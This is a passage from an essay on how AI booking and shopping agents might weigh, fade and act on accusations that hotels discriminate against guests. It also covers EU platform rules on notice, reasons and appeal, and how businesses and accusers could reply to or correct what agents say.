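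In 2022 the first accusation has faded to 0.8, and the second adds 1. In 2023 the agency's finding replaces the second guest's accusation, because both are about the same incident and Jøsang and Ismail assume that no report counts twice. The first accusation has faded to 0.64 and the finding adds 8, so *a* is 8.64. By 2026 *a* has faded to 4.42, and each test visit adds 1 to *b*.

At 28%, the agent doesn't have to warn every user, but it could reasonably mention the old finding and the recent tests when booking for a Black traveller.

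The score can mislead an agent that ignores the spread. The hotel scores 40% after a single accusation. Another hotel, with 40 well-documented cases of discrimination and 60 of fair treatment, scores 39% with a spread of 5 points. The second hotel almost certainly discriminates, against about two in five guests, while the first may never have done so. An agent that looked only at the score would give both the same warning. A beta score is closer to an estimate of how often a business discriminates, whereas a standard of proof is about whether it discriminates at all.

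Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to reports from people with poor or short records. Their formula gives a reviewer with no record a weight of zero. That would stop many fake accounts, but it would also ignore the report of a guest who opened an account to report discrimination.

### What should fade

If the hotel turned a guest away in 2021, that will still be true in 2041. But the incident gradually becomes a worse guide to what the hotel does now, as managers leave and owners sell.

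An unproved accusation should fade fastest, partly out of fairness. After ten years the clerk has left, the booking records may be gone, and an innocent hotel is less able to defend itself. World Bank officials can cut a sanction by up to half if a long delay has made the process unfair, and they generally can't open a case more than ten years after the misconduct. The lack of further accusations is also some evidence in the hotel's favour, but only if later guests would probably have reported any discrimination.

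A proved incident should lose weight more slowly than an unproved accusation, and only as evidence of how the business behaves now. If the user asks, the agent can always describe the incident accurately and include the date, so that the user can decide how much it matters: "In 2023 a state agency found that this hotel had turned away a guest because of race."

A sanction for a continuing policy should start to fade only when the business drops the policy. If a club still publishes a rule that excludes Muslims, each day the rule stays in force is new evidence of discrimination, however old the rule is.

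### Businesses that wait

Sanctions on a hotel can ease as its score fades, even if the hotel changes nothing. In the example, if no new evidence appeared after the agency's finding, the score would fall just below 80% within a year and the agent would go back to asking first. It would stop asking after eight years and stop warning after twelve. The refusal would end within a year because the score started only slightly above the threshold, not because a year is enough time to reform.

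Fading also limits how high the score can go. If one new guest a year accused the hotel, *a* would level off at 5 and the score at 74%. The agent would never refuse to book, even after ten accusations from people who didn't know each other, although the earlier calculation showed that such a record makes discrimination practically certain.

One remedy, modeled on conditional release, is for the agent to keep the official finding at full weight until it sees evidence that the hotel has changed. A hotel that had merely waited would then score 83% by 2026, and the agent would still refuse. If the monitor's ten visits had gone well, the hotel would score 42% and get a warning, and the finding could start to lose weight.

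A small hotel may not be able to pay for a monitor, so the agent should accept cheaper evidence, such as a real change of ownership or several detailed accounts from Black guests, though this evidence is easier to fake. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. For this reason, Hazard and Singh (2009) test reputation systems against a participant who exploits them for gain.

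A hotel can also change its name. Jøsang and Ismail's system assumes that nobody can do this, while the World Bank extends a ban to any company that carries on a significant part of the barred firm's business. An agent should keep a sanction in place after a name change if the owners and managers are the same, but it shouldn't hold an old finding against someone who has bought the building and replaced the management.

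A record that never fades is unfair to new owners and staff, and it gives a guilty hotel no reason to improve, because agents will avoid it either way. Even the World Bank's permanent bans are not all final. Its *Sanctions System* page lists a 2024 procedure for ending those the Bank imposed on individuals under rules from 1998 and 2001.

### Lists and scores

The World Bank's system allows for adjustments, but it produces a list that a company is either on or not on. The Bank updates the public version every three hours, and the database OpenSanctions converts it daily into a form that software can read.

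A list has advantages over a score. A company can see whether it is on the list, why, and when it might come off, so it knows what to appeal. It can't get off the list by collecting friendly reviews. Two agents that use the same list will also reach the same answer, which makes mistakes easier to notice but also more damaging.

A score such as 83% can depend on choices that nobody can justify, even though it looks more precise than a list. In the example, the agency's finding has a weight of 8. With a weight of 7, the score in June 2023 would be 81% and the agent would refuse, but with a weight of 6, it would be 79% and the agent would only ask. Changing the forgetting factor from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the 2026 score from 28% to 36%, and every user would get a warning, yet there is no obvious reason to prefer 0.8. The report card's grades for employers had a similar weakness, but its researchers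 published the results for other thresholds. A hotel that falls in an agent's rankings can't see the weights or even the score.

Lists also involve arbitrary choices, such as the one-year rule for sharing bans, but everyone can see that rule and argue about it. The bigger drawback is that a list ignores any evidence below its threshold, so a hotel with three credible accusers and no official finding would look the same as one that nobody has accused.

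It seems best to use a published rule for severe sanctions and something more flexible for mild ones. An agent acting on its own judgement might refuse to book a hotel only after an official finding of recent or continuing discrimination, and state when it will review the refusal and what would end it sooner. That rule would miss many hotels that discriminate, but the agent could still warn users about them by saying what guests allege, when it happened and whether anyone has confirmed it. The warning doesn't need a score. A score is more useful internally, for deciding which accusations the agent should check again and how soon.

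## Notice, reply and appeal under European platform law

A published rule for refusing to book helps a hotel only if somebody tells the hotel that an agent has applied it. Since 2020, European law has required online platforms to tell a business when they restrict it, give reasons and hear complaints. The two laws that contain most of these duties protect a hotel fairly well against a marketplace's own agent, but they do little or nothing when the agent belongs to an independent AI company or runs on the buyer's own device.

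### What a platform has to tell a business

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the Platform-to-Business Regulation, covers services such as marketplaces and app stores that connect businesses with consumers. Suppose a booking site wants to act on two guests' complaint that a hotel turned them away because of their race. The site has these duties:

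- It must already have listed, in its terms, the grounds on which it restricts businesses.
- If it restricts or suspends the hotel's listing, it must give written reasons by the time the restriction starts. These must refer to the specific facts, including what any outside complaint alleged.
- If it ends the hotel's account altogether, it must give its reasons 30 days ahead, with exceptions for cases such as repeated breaches of its terms.
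- It must disclose the main factors that determine its rankings, and why they matter more than others.
- It must run a free complaints system in which the hotel can explain what happened, and give the hotel an individual answer.
- It must name at least two mediators it is willing to work with, and pay a reasonable share of the cost.

Small platforms are exempt from the last two duties. The regulation's preamble counts demotion, or "dimming", as a restriction, so a site that moves the hotel from first place to ninth because of the complaint should tell the hotel why. But the site can leave the hotel in ninth place while it considers the hotel's answer, so an innocent hotel loses bookings in the meantime.

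The Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, has similar rules for anyone who posts on a platform. If the platform removes or demotes a post or listing for being illegal or breaking its terms, it must explain the decision and disclose whether software made it. The person affected has at least six months to appeal to the platform, which can't leave the appeal entirely to software. After that, they can go to a certified independent body. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform must pay the body's fees if the platform loses.

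The 2019 regulation is better suited to accusations of discrimination because it requires a platform to give reasons whether it objects to a business's listing or to how its staff behaved. The Digital Services Act requires reasons when a platform objects to information that a business posted, such as a listing for counterfeit shoes. The hotel's guests are complaining about what a clerk did at the front desk, and its listing may be entirely accurate. A lawyer could argue that the listing is still illegal content, because the Act's definition extends to information related to an unlawful activity, but the hotel doesn't need that argument to be given reasons under the 2019 regulation.

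### The proposed repeal

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of the 2019 regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It argued that the Digital Services Act had made much of the regulation redundant (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The repeal had not passed by early December 2026, so the regulation is still in force. Member states were converging on this part of the package by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). The Council announced its position on the whole package in October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which has paused its own talks after a split in its largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

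The Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act to take over from the regulation, rather than adding new duties. The Council's note describes the proposal as repealing "provisions of" the regulation, so some of it may survive. If the duty to give reasons goes, a hotel demoted by a site because of its staff's conduct will have to depend on the debatable reading of "illegal content". The hotel could also lose the 30 days' warning before a site closes its account, which the Digital Services Act doesn't require.

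### How often appeals succeed

According to European Commission figures, users have appealed about 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves since 2024, and the platforms have reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

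These figures don't mean that 30% or 52% of all the platforms' decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Most of the decisions also concerned posts and personal accounts. Appeals about discrimination would probably settle fewer disputes, because a reviewer can check a deleted post against the rules but can't go back to what a clerk said to a guest. The 2019 regulation makes platforms publish the number and outcome of complaints from businesses, but there seems to be no EU-wide total. Still, platforms reverse nearly a third of the decisions that people challenge, so a developer that offers no appeal is probably leaving a lot of mistakes uncorrected.

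### Whose agent it is

Whether a hotel has any of these rights depends mostly on who runs the agent.

| Who runs the agent | Duties under the 2019 regulation | Duties under the Digital Services Act | Where the law is silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace | All of them | Reasons and appeal, if the listing is illegal or breaks the terms | Whether skipping a hotel for one user is a restriction |
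| An independent AI company | At most those of a search engine | Probably none to a business that has posted nothing there | Notice, reply and appeal |
| The buyer, on their own device | None | None | Everything the agent does with what it finds |

When a marketplace runs the agent, it is hard to decide what counts as a restriction. If a booking site's staff put the hotel on an internal list, the site has clearly restricted it. If the site's assistant reads the complaint while helping one user and suggests another hotel, the site can reply that it restricted nobody and only answered a question. Ten thousand such answers do as much damage as the list, but no court seems to have ruled on whether together they amount to a restriction. If they don't, a site can avoid the duty to give reasons by leaving the judgement to its model instead of writing a rule. The duty to disclose ranking factors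 would be harder to avoid, because those factors include mechanisms for demoting businesses.

The 2019 regulation mostly doesn't cover an independent company's agent, because it applies to a marketplace or similar service only if that service has a contract with the business. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that a shopping agent doesn't need a contract, since it can visit a retailer's website and buy on the consumer's behalf like any other visitor. A retailer that signs up to sell inside an AI company's app probably does have a contract. The company could therefore owe reasons to that retailer but not to retailers without a contract.

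The agent might instead count as a search engine, which needs no contract. A search engine has to publish its main ranking factors. If it demotes or removes a website after someone outside the company complains, it also has to let the owner read the complaint, a duty meant partly to stop competitors from abusing complaints. But it doesn't have to tell the owner about the demotion or removal, and the duty probably doesn't cover an angry review that the agent found by itself. Göhsl adds that an AI system that answers without citing websites may not be a search engine at all.

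The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, takes both definitions from the 2019 regulation, so legislators would have to rewrite them if they repealed that regulation. Göhsl wants the new definitions to cover AI agents. That would close a gap in competition law, but it wouldn't by itself give a small hotel a right of reply.

If the agent runs on the buyer's own device, the buyer is choosing where to shop and is as free to refuse a business as someone who reads the reviews personally. It would be absurd to make travellers write to every hotel they reject. But the agent may rely on a search engine or a downloaded blacklist, whose providers affect far more than one purchase. The search engine still has its own duties. The blacklist's publisher has none under either law unless it also runs a service that one of them covers, although the hotel may be able to sue over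 a false statement.

The 2019 regulation protects only businesses established in the EU, and only in their sales to consumers. A hotel in Ohio has no rights under it, and the United States has no comparable general law. A company's purchasing agent can drop a supplier over an accusation without notice or explanation, even though losing one corporate customer may hurt the supplier more than losing a hundred shoppers.

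### Finding out

If an agent silently avoids a hotel, the hotel can see that its bookings have fallen but not why, and even the fall can be hard to detect. Suppose the hotel normally gets 100 bookings a month, and chance alone moves the figure by about 10 either way. If an agent that brings 20% of its guests stops recommending it, the loss of 20 bookings is twice the normal variation and stands out within a month. If the agent brings only 5% of its guests, the hotel needs about 16 months of figures before the loss stands out equally clearly. Changes in the weather or a new competitor nearby would lengthen that time.

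The hotel can investigate by posing as a customer. If it asks an agent for a room in the town 200 times and the agent names similar hotels in most answers but never this one, the hotel has evidence that the agent is excluding it. This is a correspondence experiment with the agent as its subject, and a trade association could run it for all its members. The experiment would not show why the agent excludes the hotel, and the agent's own explanation may be unreliable.

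Proposals to regulate shopping agents have mostly aimed to inform the shopper. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher suggest standardised, externally audited disclosures of which sources an agent consults and how it weighs its recommendations. They also want an off button so that people can make politically significant purchases themselves, for example during a boycott. Such disclosures could show that an agent takes accusations into account, but not that it has left out a particular hotel.

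A simpler remedy is to require the agent to tell the user whenever an accusation changes what it recommends on its own judgement, and the developer to keep a record. Once the developer has recorded its agents steering, say, 50 customers away from one business, it should write to that business. It can find an address on the business's website, so it doesn't need a contract with the business.

### Why each decision can't have a hearing

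Counting customers before sending a notice also keeps the work manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accusations change an agent's recommendation 100,000 times a month, and that these cases involve 500 businesses. If each review took an hour, the developer would need more than 600 people working full time to review every recommendation, but about three to review every business. The developer should therefore review its standing judgement about a business rather than every recommendation that follows from it.

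In English and American law, a statement can be defamatory only if someone other than its subject receives it, so giving the hotel reasons in a private notice is fairly safe, while repeating the accusation to users or the public is riskier. But a private notice can endanger the accuser. If the hotel learns that a Black guest complained about the night of 3 March, it can probably identify the guest, and if the accuser is a cleaner, she may lose her job. Yet if the notice leaves out the date, an innocent hotel can't check its records. The Digital Services Act lets a platform name the person who reported something only when this is strictly necessary. A developer could follow the same rule and give the date but not the name, withholding more if the accuser works for the business or has asked for this.

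Businesses and their rivals can also exploit published rules. The 2019 regulation therefore requires platforms to disclose their main ranking factors, but not their algorithms or anything that would help someone manipulate the results. The same division seems right for agents. An agent can safely publish that it refuses to book only after an official finding, because a rival can't easily forge one. But if it published that it ignores reviews from accounts less than six months old, a rival would know exactly how long to keep an account before posting a false review.

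### Replies and corrections

The easiest right to offer a business is to have its reply appear beside the accusation. When the agent tells a user what the two guests allege, it adds a sentence giving the hotel's answer. Nobody has to decide whose account is true, so the developer can do this for thousands of businesses.

A reply shouldn't change the agent's estimate much unless it contains something the agent can check. Suppose an accusation has made it 40% probable that a hotel discriminates. Among hotels that reply, 95% of the innocent ones and 85% of the guilty ones deny everything, so a denial lowers the probability only to 37%. Now suppose 30% of innocent hotels can produce records showing that they were full that night, but only 3% of guilty ones can. Those records would lower the probability to about 6%. The agent shouldn't treat silence as a confession, because many firms don't reply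 to notices. Fewer than a third of the firms that received a World Bank notice sent an explanation, and a family hotel may never open the email.

Replies may also fail to keep customers, as Wolf River says happened with one of its customers. When an accusation is demonstrably false, the business needs a correction that stops the agent from repeating it.

An error is easier to correct when all copies of a model can consult the same correction. Retraining the model for every error would be slow, so the developer would keep a list of corrections that each copy checks before it mentions or acts on an accusation. Each entry has to describe the false claim, because an agent that is only blocked from one web page could still find the claim elsewhere, such as on Reddit. A copy that somebody has downloaded to their own device will miss the correction unless it checks the list, and other companies'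 agents will miss it unless the developers share their lists. If they do share them, a wrong correction could hide a true complaint from the users of all their agents.

A developer could also publish a page for each business showing how the developer's agents describe the business, along with their sources, the business's reply and any corrections. The business could then spot a mistake before losing many customers. But a page listing every accusation the agents have found would be a public blacklist, even if it included the business's reply. The page should include only what the agents already show users, and the developer can send the rest to the business privately. Because the wording of a model's answers varies each time, the developer would need to publish a sample of answers to common questions and collect a new sample after every update.

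A severe sanction requires more than this. Before a developer's agents refuse a hotel on their own judgement or share its name with other companies, a person should review the case and the hotel should have a chance to answer. The reviewer can't discover what the clerk said, but can check that the agent has the right hotel, count the separate witnesses and read any official finding. A traveller who needs a room tonight doesn't have to wait for this review, because the agent can immediately give the warning and the hotel's reply and let the traveller choose.

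### When wealthy firms use the appeals

The most serious objection to all these channels is that the firms best able to use them may be the ones with the most to hide. A hotel chain can have a lawyer answer every accusation within a day, while the guest who made the accusation has to fit the dispute around a job and has probably stopped checking for replies.

Suppose guests make 1,000 accusations against chains and 1,000 against small hotels, and 40% of each are true. The chains appeal against 90% of theirs and the small hotels against 10%. If an overworked reviewer removes half of the appealed accusations, whether or not they are true, 550 remain against the chains and 950 against the small hotels. The removed accusations include 180 true ones against the chains and 20 against the small hotels. An agent that reads the remaining accusations will conclude that chains discriminate much less,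 although both groups behaved identically. People might even take the developer's high reversal rate as evidence that its appeals were fair.

Existing law provides partial safeguards. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to suspend the handling of their complaints. Under the 2019 regulation, the mediator considers the two sides' size and financial strength when proposing how to split the costs. Non-profit associations can also go to court on behalf of small businesses if they disclose who funds them. These rules help small hotels in disputes with large platforms, but they don't help a guest who has a complaint against a large hotel.

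The limits on what an appeal can achieve matter most here. A business should be able to add a reply to any accusation, but to remove one only by showing an error that somebody else can check, such as the wrong hotel or a lawsuit that doesn't exist. A chain's lawyers could then file many replies without getting true complaints removed. Developers should also publish how many appeals succeed for large and small firms separately, which would expose the pattern in the example.

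The accuser needs the same rights as the business. If a booking site deletes a guest's review, the guest can appeal under the Digital Services Act, because they posted the review there. If an AI company's agent stops mentioning the review after the hotel complains, the review stays online, but the guest can't appeal and has no way of knowing that the agent dropped it. The developer should therefore try to contact the accuser, usually through the site that carries the review, and let them answer the hotel's evidence before accepting a correction. If the developer can't reach the accuser, it should keep the accusation on file so that it can recognize a similar one from another guest as the second.
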